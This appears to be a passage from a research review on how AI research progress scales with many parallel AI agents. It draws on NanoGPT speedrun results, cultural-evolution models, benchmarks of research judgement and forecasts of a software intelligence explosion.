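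A fixed task also ends before its results can affect later work. Better chip programs could speed up all later experiments, and a new mathematical method could open up problems nobody had considered. But the easiest improvements can be made only once, so a field that has used 100 agents for a year faces harder problems than one that has used ten. An experiment that gives every group the same starting point cannot measure either effect. It also leaves out the choice of what to work on, because people have already picked a task that is worth doing and can be scored.

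The larger groups in these experiments also had more equipment. For the attention program, Wang and colleagues gave each agent its own high-end graphics chip for testing, so one team of 100 needed 140 chips for 12 hours, 100 for testing and 40 to run the model. If an AI company added agents without buying more chips, many agents would have to wait to run their tests, and the extra ones would contribute less than they did here.

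## Human and AI effort on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in AI research to train a small language model, with about 124 million parameters, as fast as possible. Contestants train the model until its loss on unseen web text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, falls to 3.28. Everyone uses the same data and eight Nvidia H100 chips, but contestants may change the model's design, the training method and the code. Unlike the fixed tasks given to agent teams, the contest has no set end, and each winning entry becomes the starting point for the next.

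When the contest began in May 2024, a run took 45 minutes. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reports that 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The code for every record is public, often with a note on where the idea came from.

Researchers can rarely measure both effort and progress in AI research. The NanoGPT speedrun measures progress as training time on fixed hardware, so better chips can't be mistaken for better ideas, and its public history allows a rough estimate of the work behind each record. Some of the results also matter outside the contest. The third record introduced Muon, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training), which developers later used for much larger models such as Kimi K2. Other tricks may work only on small models, however. The history also leaves out every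 idea that failed.

### Where the improvements came from

In April 2026 METR used an AI coding assistant to help classify the 77 records by the origin of their ideas. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, ideas adapted from existing work sped it up by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, used an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

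METR also rated how non-obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speed-up of 31 times, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for the deeper ideas. One contributor gained 30 per cent mostly by adopting a newly released library. The ratings are subjective, and the factor for Muon does not include its benefits to larger models.

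Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human. METR rated all four shallow or moderate, and none was an invention. One agent, Station, discovered that a setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had missed for months. METR cautions that four randomly chosen recent human records might look similar, and that nobody has disclosed how much computation the agents used or how many attempts failed.

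### What a 1 per cent improvement costs

In July 2026 METR estimated the human effort behind the records. Two prolific contributors said that six of their records had taken about 142 hours in total. Together these records made training 9.8 per cent faster, so each 1 per cent took about 14 hours. METR also had a language model read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed. For the six records with reported times, the model's total was 37 per cent too low, so METR scaled up all the model's estimates to correct for this.

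This gave about 1,650 hours of work over two years, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour. Since early 2025, each further 1 per cent improvement has taken about 16 hours of work, or very roughly $2,500. Before that, a 1 per cent improvement cost about $200, because contributors were mostly borrowing ideas that other researchers had already developed.

The true effort could easily be twice the estimate. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR did not count. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. The language model's estimates for individual records are also poor. It gave about 7 hours for a small code change that took its contributor 40 hours of reading and experiments.

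### How far agents' money goes

METR uses the human cost to define an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. On a smaller budget, the agent would achieve more than humans, and on a larger one it would achieve less. The measure works only while agents' returns diminish faster than humans' do.

METR ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, when training took about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 chips for experiments. METR then retested the agents' programs, because training times and losses vary by chance. The retests showed no improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent faster.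 The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as mostly adjusting settings.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed human cost. If humans could achieve a 1 per cent improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. The finding that the agents' improvements were small is firmer because it does not depend on this assumption.

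Even if an agent is better value than a human for the first $1,000, running it ten times may not produce ten times the improvement. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. Agents pick the low apples cheaply but can't reach the high ones, so a second run has no low apples left to pick. GPT-5.5's behaviour fits this picture. It tried about 650 versions of the program, mostly different combinations of a few settings.

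### Agents with and without human records

The AI company Prime Intellect has run agents on another track of the contest, which fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of time. Contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that over two weeks in May, agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 chip-hours. The best result, from Opus, took 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

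The agents relied heavily on human work. They could read other contestants' submissions, and the winning program used several methods that people had recently published there, including one called Contra-Muon. Opus found Contra-Muon only because the researchers restarted it after it had stopped working, which led it to check for new submissions. Opus beat the human record by 60 steps, about 20 of which came from a final round of removing harmful components and retuning some settings. The researchers intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check on progress. When they required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

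One possible reason was that the agents paid too much attention to other people's submissions. In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested this by cutting off internet access in 153 runs with 18 models. Agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. The table shows the best runs of six models.

| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Days of work | Share of gap to human record closed |
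|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Two runs of the same model with the same software typically differed by 54 steps after a day by chance, so small differences in the table mean little. *Prime Agent*, a companion paper, found that the choice of software for running the agent made little difference to the final records compared with this noise. But the noise is far too small to explain Fable 5's lead.

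Fable 5 evidently did not need to read the latest submissions to make most of the progress that people had made. But none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ingredients all resembled published ones. The better models found much the same ideas as the weaker ones but tested them more carefully, for example by repeating borderline experiments and returning to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed.

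Agents did worse than Fable 5 in NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the AI company Intology. According to Prime Intellect, they had about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access and recovered less than 10 per cent of five months of human progress. Fable 5 had more than three times as long. In Prime Intellect's own runs, the share of the gap closed ranged from 7 to 82 per cent, depending on the model. The results are compatible if Intology used weaker models, or if its agents had a harder set of human improvements to recover.

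A model without internet access can still use what it learned in training. When METR started Opus 4.7 from a record set in 2024, the agent wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named one of them. Fable 5 may also have remembered some of the methods it used, so its 82 per cent is weak evidence that it can discover them.

METR's classification shows that human contestants also recombined existing ideas. This is often the way to make progress that takes the least work, since METR estimates that an invented improvement takes about eight times as much work per 1 per cent gain as an imported one. The dispute matters more once the borrowed ideas run out. If agents can only recombine, a larger number of them will use up the available ideas sooner and then depend on people for more.

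### Crowding and used-up ideas

The economists' formula shows how much crowding (through λ) and used-up ideas (through β) each add to the cost of progress. R researchers put in R hours of work every hour, so dividing R by the rate of progress gives the work needed for a 1 per cent improvement:

hours per 1 per cent ∝ R^(1−λ) × A^β

If λ is 0.5, a hundred agents use ten times as many hours for each 1 per cent improvement as one agent does. The extra hours are no longer needed if 99 of the agents stop. Progress also takes more hours as ideas are used up, and that increase remains however many researchers leave.

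METR found that the human effort needed for a 1 per cent improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies that β was close to zero over that range. The contributors suggested that good ideas were becoming scarcer but their tools and intuition were improving. METR doubts that the effort required would stay stable over a wider range, and its evidence for stability is weak because it comes largely from the language model's unreliable estimates.

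These estimates contain almost no information about λ. METR had the language model estimate how long a single engineer would have needed for each record, even if several people had worked on it in parallel. The method therefore leaves out most duplicated work, such as a month someone spent on an improvement that another person published first.

Prime Intellect's August runs provide separate evidence about β, because each used one agent and one set of chips throughout. Fable 5 removed 280 steps on its first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days. All five models in the table that ran for much longer than a day slowed after the first day. Crowding is unlikely to have caused the slowdown, although the agents could start helpers of their own.

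If A is the inverse of the number of steps, Fable 5's slowdown corresponds to a β of about 20, so every 3.5 per cent improvement halved its pace. This estimate comes from two points in one run, which the researchers had continued because it was doing well after a day. Tan and colleagues found that agents can also slow down because they get stuck in old habits. Even so, the estimate is far above METR's value near zero. If β had been 20 for the human contestants, doubling the training speed would have made further progress take a million times as much effort.

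The track that counts steps allows fewer kinds of change than the other. But there were also dozens of human contestants, who had more than a year and new papers to read, while an isolated agent has only the ideas it can recall or work out in a few days. So β seems to depend on who is searching and what they can learn from others, as well as on the problem itself.

### Two tests of parallel research

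Trammell has proposed using the speedrun to measure how well research can be divided among many AI agents. One test would give increasingly large groups of agents the same amount of time to speed up training. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents start to mostly duplicate work or lose time to coordination, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The test would measure the parallelization ceiling as well as λ.

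Even if every group starts from the same program, a larger group reaches the harder problems sooner. Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 20, and one agent begins at a pace that would bring a 1 per cent improvement over the whole period. A hundred agents would begin ten times as fast but finish with only six times the improvement, so simply comparing the results would suggest a λ of 0.39. Researchers could avoid this error by recording how long each group takes to reach the same number of steps. In the formula, a hundred agents would need a tenth of the time one agent needs, whatever the value of β.

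A single run of this test with 100 agents would cost about $1 million if each agent had the budget that METR allowed, and researchers would need several runs at each group size because results vary widely between identical runs. They would also have to decide whether to give every agent its own chips or give each group the same total number, whatever its size. An AI company short of chips would learn more from the second option.

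The other test, which Trammell suggests in the paper accompanying the proposal, uses the history of records. If two improvements work equally well with or without each other, different people could have found them at the same time. If one helps only after the other is in place, people probably had to find them in sequence. Researchers could add past improvements to an old version of the program, separately and in combination, and compare the time saved. If 16 improvements were independent, 16 researchers could in principle have found them in one round. If four of them formed a chain, each depending on the one before, finding all 16 would take at least four rounds, however many researchers took part.

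The evidence is mixed on whether people could have pursued the speedrun's improvements in parallel. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 improvements, with rough savings of between half a second and 4 seconds each. That suggests many small gains that people could have pursued in parallel, but the list does not show whether each would have worked without the others. In Prime Intellect's August runs, some changes interacted. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together, and Kimi K3 removed two methods behind its previous record after a new method made them useless.

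This test would also miss some obstacles to finding improvements in parallel. Two improvements may work independently even though the first gave somebody the idea for the second. Other improvements had to wait for outside events, such as the release of the library that brought a 30 per cent gain, however many people were competing. The history can therefore show which improvements were technically separable, but a larger group might still not have found them all at once.

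Nobody appears to have published either test on the speedrun. In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues gave groups of up to 100 agents the same 12 hours, but on other tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a related measurement as future work, namely the return to research when effort and technology are not both growing at steady rates.

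## Which human findings apply to copies of an AI model

Until somebody runs such tests, forecasters can only use their judgment about how much of the evidence on people applies to copies of an AI model. A single exponent estimated from human populations can't be applied to copies, because a larger population helps people through several mechanisms, and copies lack some of them. That isn't always bad for AI research, since people needed large populations partly to make up for their short memories and their mistakes in copying one another. Researchers without those problems could progress faster and yet gain less from extra colleagues.

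| Mechanism | In human populations | In copies of one model | Consequence for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying loss | Learners usually fall short of the person they copy, and a large population makes up for it | Files copy exactly, but most attempted improvements still fail | Faster progress at any size, usually with less benefit from adding agents |
| Variation | People differ in training, habits and mistakes | Copies make similar attempts unless developers vary them | Less benefit from adding agents |
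| Divided knowledge | Each person knows things that others don't | Copies begin with the same knowledge and diverge only through their work | Less benefit from adding agents at first |
| Selection | Learners can often see who does best | Agents choose well with a verifier and often poorly without one | Depends on the task |
| Ability | A growing profession recruits less able people | Every copy is equally able | More benefit from adding agents |
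| Coordination | New colleagues need years of training and may leave | Copies can share code, logs and working memory at once | More benefit from adding agents, up to some ceiling |
| Limited brains and lives | Nobody can hold all of a society's knowledge | One model holds far more, but its agents forget what they don't record | Less need for a population to store knowledge |

The clearest advantage of copies is that the millionth is as able as the first. By contrast, Ekerdt and Wu found that the average ability of human researchers fell as their profession grew, so forecasters who borrow λ from counts of human researchers may set it too low. Another advantage, which Trammell mentions, is that AI researchers presumably won't be tempted to leave and start a competitor.

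### Copying without loss

In Henrich's model, a population needs many learners mainly because most of them fall short of the person they copy. An AI company can copy a program exactly. The model's equation for progress per generation is −a + b(0.577 + ln N), where a is the copying loss and N is the population size. If b = 1 and a = 7, a population of 1,000 improves by 0.49 per generation and a population of a million by 7.4, about fifteen times as much. If copying is exact, so that a = 0, the same two populations improve by 7.5 and 14.4, and a thousandfold increase in numbers multiplies progress by only 1.9.

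In both cases the extra people add the same amount, 6.9. That is a huge proportional gain if copying losses have cancelled nearly all of the smaller population's progress, and a modest one if they haven't. Between these two population sizes, removing the loss lowers the equivalent λ from about 0.4 to 0.1. A thousand researchers without the loss also progress slightly faster than a million with it.

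With a = 0, meaning exact copying, Henrich's equation describes best-of-N repeated in every generation. Everyone starts from the current best version, their N attempts vary around it, and the best attempt becomes the next starting point. The expected lead of the best attempt grows very slowly with N. Exact copying is therefore a reason to expect fast progress from AI researchers, but it gives little reason to think that running many more of them would bring a large benefit.

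However, setting a = 0 overstates how well the agents would do, because a covers everything in the model that makes a typical attempt worse than the original. A researcher who tries to improve a good program usually makes it worse, even if they started from a perfect copy. Exact copying only guarantees that the old version is still available when a change fails.

Suppose a typical change makes a program 7 units worse, and the group keeps the old program unless an agent beats it. If the results follow Henrich's Gumbel curve, ten agents improve the program by 0.009 units per round on average, a hundred by 0.09, a thousand by 0.74 and a million by 7.4. Up to a few hundred agents, progress is almost proportional to their number, because nearly every attempt fails and each extra agent adds another chance of success. Past about a thousand, successes are common and extra agents mostly increase the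 size of the best one, so going from a thousand agents to a million multiplies progress by ten.

The benefit of numbers depends on how often attempts fail, as it did in Nelson's analysis of parallel Air Force projects. In Henrich's original model, groups of ten or a hundred people would lose a skill at which attempts often fail. Groups of agents with exact copies of the skill would instead improve slowly, and could gain a lot by growing.

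Exact copying also applies only to what somebody has written down. *Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, suggests that AI will help people pass on documented knowledge more accurately. But research also depends on unrecorded knowledge, such as why a colleague abandoned an experiment. Trammell points out that new AI instances can start with identical contexts as well as identical weights. A company can therefore copy an agent along with all the information in its context, while no human teacher can pass on everything they have in mind to a student. Trammell expects this to cause a large, one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

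But copying an agent's working memory also copies its habits. Tan and colleagues' agents improved more after losing their memories and keeping only their best program, so a team that copies one agent's whole context a hundred times may get a hundred agents stuck at the same point.

### How different the copies are

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, measured how much identical agents duplicate one another. They gave groups of 2 to 16 agents questions from seven tests covering arithmetic, logic, common sense and medicine. The agents ran on three small open models, and either voted independently or debated for four rounds. In some groups every agent had the same model and instructions. Other groups mixed the models, gave each agent a different persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician, or did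 both.

Groups of identical agents stopped improving once they had about four members. Sixteen identical agents got 65.3 per cent of answers right by voting, while two agents that differed in both model and persona got 67.7 per cent. This comparison may exaggerate the value of variety, because the figure for identical agents is an average over three models, and a mixed group can benefit from containing the best of them. But when all groups drew on the same three models, four agents with different personas still got 76.1 per cent right, compared with 73.6 per cent for 16 agents with the same persona.

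Yang and colleagues also estimated how many independent lines of reasoning each group contained. They converted each agent's reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how many distinct directions the vectors covered. The result is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and equals the number of agents if the vectors are unrelated. On a science test, groups of identical agents averaged 1.20 and the most varied groups averaged 1.52. Any two answers to the same question will have much in common, so the difference between these averages is more informative than how low they both are.

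In debates on the science test, giving agents personas made their reasoning more varied but lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy tended to be high when agents reached the right answer through many lines of reasoning and wrong answers through few.

The plateau at four agents came much earlier than in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where performance on most tasks still improved somewhat beyond 20 agents. One reason is that a vote succeeds only if the right answer is also the most popular, whereas a search with a verifier needs just one agent to succeed. Yang and colleagues also tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on short questions, and caution that larger models or longer tasks might give different results.

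A standard statistical formula shows how correlation limits a vote or an average. Suppose that N agents estimate the same quantity with errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent agents:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between agents' errors, ρ, is 0.1, then 1,000 agents average out error about as well as 10 independent ones. Averaging cancels the errors peculiar to each agent but not the error they all share, so no number of agents can do better than 1/ρ independent ones, and a million do hardly any better than 1,000.

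The 1,000 agents can still have more than ten distinct ideas. A shared error raises or lowers all their attempts together without making them the same, and in a search the group keeps its best attempt. If scores follow a normal distribution, correlation multiplies the best agent's expected lead over the average by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.1, the best of 1,000 agents leads by 3.07 standard deviations instead of 3.24, which is as good as the best of more than 500 independent agents. The lead becomes small only when the agents are nearly identical. At ρ = 0.9, it is 1.02 standard deviations, about the same as for the best of four independent agents.

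Neither calculation covers ideas that a model never has. If each copy has one chance in a thousand of trying some approach, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a thousand copies will try it. If the model's training rules the approach out, adding more copies won't help, but a different model might find it.

The game of Go shows how much a different kind of player can add. Brinkmann and colleagues describe research finding that the quality of professional players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. People copied some of AlphaGo's moves but also began to play moves that neither earlier professionals nor AlphaGo had used. AlphaGo was also stronger than any human, so difference alone may not explain the improvement.

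*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI agents have the range of ideas of a human research community. Agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers that people in the field published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human communities' range. They were better at finding directions that people later pursued than at turning those directions into concrete approaches.

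When experts reviewed the agents' proposals and human papers without knowing which were which, the proposals that matched no human paper did worst. Some of these proposals might be opportunities that people overlooked, but at least in these fields, the agents usually had weaker ideas when they departed from what people were doing.

### What variety is worth

Exact copying and similar attempts have opposite effects in Henrich's model. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, used the model to study the balance between these effects among people who use AI in creative work. They assumed that AI lowers both a, because users make fewer errors, and b, because users' results become more alike. In their main comparison, people who take advice from AI but do the work themselves have a 20 per cent lower a and a 5 per cent lower b. For people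 who let AI do the work, both are 50 per cent lower.

In the simulations, populations that let AI do the work were ahead at first, but those that only took its advice overtook them after 18 generations. This is because letting AI do the work halves both a and b in the equation, which halves a population's progress. At a = 7 and b = 1, the progress of 1,000 people would fall from 0.49 to 0.24 per generation, while taking advice would raise it to 1.5. Yet letting AI do the work spreads within a group, because each person who switches gets a better result on average. The percentages are assumptions, so the simulations show that such a trap is possible, but not how likely it is.

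Copies of one model are a more extreme case, with little or no copying loss and possibly much less variation. With no copying loss (a = 0), 1,000 copies would need only 6.5 per cent of the human variation (b) to progress as fast as 1,000 people with a copying loss of 7. A million copies would need 51 per cent to keep up with a million such people. Exact copying therefore easily makes up for similarity between agents in a small group, but similarity could be a serious problem in a very large one.

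Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones through fine-tuning and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works. In Henrich's model, more variety would help a lot. With no copying loss, raising b by a fifth would help a group of 1,000 as much as making it 4.5 times larger, and a group of a million as much as making it 18 times larger, so a company with huge numbers of agents would have good reason to pay for variety.

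It is hard to add variety without losing ability. Yang and colleagues got some variety from personas, which take almost no effort to add, but if a company owns the best model, any other models it brings in will usually be weaker. In Henrich's model, an agent whose typical attempt is two units worse than its colleagues' is worth only 14 per cent of a normal agent, unless its attempts also vary more. Trammell's prediction is about the long run, but *IdeaTaste* suggests that for now, agents' more unusual ideas tend to be worse than their other ideas.

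### Choosing what to build on

Varied attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one to build on. Henrich's model assumes that learners can tell, and a verifier can make that judgement for AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already measured all ten, so scores could show which method worked best. The strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted.

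Many research decisions come before there is anything to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers who took no part in that discussion would agree with the choice 77 per cent of the time.

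Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Still, being good at carrying out tasks does not seem to make a model much better at this kind of judgement.

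Adding copies would not correct some of the errors that Baig and colleagues found. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' estimates of which was better by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When they were not shown the question, they did 17 percentage points better on the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question. A thousand copies with the same bias would tend to vote for the same wrong proposal. The formula for averaging correlated errors is therefore a better guide to how well a group of copies judges ideas than to how many ideas it has. Longer reasoning did help Fable 5, which scored 48 per cent on its lowest reasoning setting and 60 per cent on its highest.

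The human standard is not very high either. Before discussing the proposals, and with no filtering for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. They had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this kind of test gives either side enough to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed.

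Still, a gap of this size would matter when there are many proposals to choose from. If quality and scores are both normally distributed, a judge who picks the better of two random proposals 60 per cent of the time gives scores that correlate with quality at 0.31. For a judge who is right 77 per cent of the time, the correlation is 0.75. Out of 1,000 proposals, the weaker judge's favourite would on average be one standard deviation above the mean, about as good as a perfect judge's pick from four proposals. The stronger judge's favourite would be as good as a perfect judge's pick from about 80. Both figures are optimistic, because Baig and colleagues deliberately chose pairs with a clear difference. An AI company can rely less on judgement by trying more of the ideas, but then it needs enough chips to run the experiments.

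### Limited brains and short lives

Some people who think about AI forecasting doubt that evidence about human culture is relevant to AI at all. They argue that humans needed culture to get around limits that AI does not have. One account of those limits is the cultural brain hypothesis, which Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues explored in a simulation. Knowledge helps an animal survive, but storing more of it takes a larger brain, which is harder to feed and makes birth more difficult. The simulated animals learn by themselves or from others, and their survival depends on how much useful knowledge they acquire and how large their brains are. Under some conditions, larger brains and better social learning reinforce each other until a group knows far more than any member could have found out alone.

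The resources a model needs grow roughly in proportion to its size, while those a human brain needs grow faster than its size. A model also doesn't have to age or die, so it doesn't need to pass its knowledge to a new generation that starts from nothing. If a single system can keep growing and learning, it may do better by learning directly from the world than by belonging to a population of learners. For example, Brinkmann and colleagues recount that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, began without any record of human games, rediscovered human strategies by playing against itself, and then went beyond them.

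However, Go is unusually suited to learning alone, because a computer can play millions of games against itself and every game ends with a definite result. But experiments in AI research can take days and often give ambiguous results. Language models also learned most of what they know from human writing, which is social learning on a very large scale. At least one proponent of the argument accepts that AI will need social learning in practice to use the knowledge people have already accumulated.

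Today's agents also have something like a lifespan. A model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so an agent's discoveries are lost when its session ends unless it records them. *TerraLingua* (2026) puts language-model agents in a simulated world where they gather food, reproduce and die, but can leave texts for others to read and build on. It argues that agents with fixed weights can accumulate knowledge only in such lasting records, and that without them agents keep rediscovering similar solutions. In its experiments, lasting texts supported cooperation, shared norms and more complex behaviour. The researchers designed these agents to have short lives, but an agent that runs out of room in its context has a similar problem.

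The argument from individual limits is more convincing about storing knowledge than about finding it. A company can keep a technique on a disk, so it doesn't need a large population to avoid losing it the way the Tasmanians lost bone points. The evidence from Tasmania and from Pacific toolkits may largely reflect how well populations keep what they have, so it is of little use in deciding how many AI researchers a company should run. But a model with a perfect memory still has to test new ideas. If a thousand experiments each take a day, one agent running them in sequence needs almost three years, while a thousand agents with enough chips could finish them in a day.

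Continual learning could change this balance. If developers regularly trained every copy on what all the others had discovered, the copies would depend less on written records and repeat less old work, but they would also become more alike. If each copy instead learned only from its own work, the group would become more varied, as Trammell hopes, but the copies would again have to learn from one another.

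## Parallel researchers in models of recursive improvement

Forecasters who model recursive improvement usually treat a company's AI workforce as a single quantity of research effort, R, ignoring how varied the copies are and how well they judge one another's ideas. They put R into the economists' formula, in which the growth rate of A, here the level of software, is c × R^λ × A^(−β). R grows only as fast as companies can hire when the researchers are human, but better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Progress in A therefore raises R, which speeds up further progress in A.

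### The condition for acceleration

Suppose that AI does all the research at a company whose stock of chips stays the same, and that software twice as good lets those chips run twice as many researchers. R is then proportional to A, so A can take its place in the formula:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that the returns parameter r = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, software improves by the same percentage each year. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce can compensate, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

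Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with AIs that each write one research paper a month. A company starts with one AI, and after two papers the same chips can run two. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, it lasts 1.5 months. If each later doubling also lasts three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Real software has limits, so r must eventually fall, but Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect those limits to lie just above human ability.

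In the formula, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ), or equivalently 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), times as long as the last. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ affects how sharply. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month. They ignore duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ to 1, so the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and A would become infinite after 81 days. With the same r but λ = 0.3, the next three doublings would take 26, 23 and 20 days, and A would become infinite after 232 days.

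λ also sets the size of the first jump when a company switches from human researchers to a much larger number of AI ones, whatever the value of r. A company with r below 1 could therefore see progress suddenly become ten times as fast and then slowly lose speed. Another with r above 1 could begin with such a small jump that nobody notices the acceleration for years.

### What past software progress implies about r

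As long as growth is steady, historical data can identify only the ratio r, the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in each field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition (training efficiency) | 1.4 |
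| Learning by trial and error (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, where the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. Their roughest estimate divides a median improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

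These figures mostly measure how little computing power a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Eth and Davidson raise them to a range of roughly 1 to 4, because software progress also produces more capable models, and because better prompting, fine-tuning and tools add to the gains from better training. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all this progress while their supply of chips was growing quickly, and a company with a fixed supply would find new algorithms more slowly.

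Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate r by adjusting a figure of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it to 2.8 to account for the extra ability that efficient training makes possible, then raise it to 4 for improvements made after training. They cut it to 3 to hold constant the computing power for experiments, and to 1.7 to allow for the easy discoveries that researchers could make each time larger computers became available. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because software will be closer to its limits by the time AI can do all the research. This gives an r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and a chance of about 60 per cent that r is above 1.

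The estimate of r depends more on the adjustments than on the measurement. For example, the factor of 2 for ability lies between estimates of 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity, and neither comes from direct observation of AI researchers. If the true factor were 1.5 and the other steps stayed the same, r would be about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden describe their work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and an r of 1.2 is best read as leaving open whether the true value is above or below 1.

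### When experiments need chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If the number of researchers rises a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run a thousandth as many experiments. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by making research effort a product of labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C:

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

The weight α is the share of progress that comes from labour. Since R enters the growth formula with the power λ, adding researchers alone makes the rate of progress scale as R to the power λα. Davidson and Houlden use λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, which gives a power of 0.3. A thousand times as many researchers would then make progress 8 times as fast, compared with 63 times if chips also grew a thousandfold. The condition for acceleration also becomes harder to meet, because λα/β now has to exceed 1. Their estimate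 of 1.2 is for this ratio.

They apply the model to the scenario from Forethought's interviews, with 30 copies of each researcher thinking 30 times as fast. The copies multiply the rate of software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8. λ doesn't reduce the gain from faster thinking, but the shortage of chips does, so the extra speed multiplies the rate by another 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast.

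Other methods gave widely varying estimates. The five interviewees' direct answers implied that software progress would become 10 times as fast, and their answers about each source of improvement added up to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden settle on 8 times, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because less capable AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

In their simulations, there is about a 60 per cent chance that software alone produces more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it produces more than ten. These results depend heavily on the initial eightfold jump in the pace of progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If every parameter takes its median value, r drops from 1.2 to 1 after software has covered only a sixth of the distance to those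 limits. By then the pace has risen by less than a third, so nearly all of the speed-up in that case comes from the initial jump. For forecasting the first few years after automation, a good estimate of λ might be more useful than a better estimate of r.

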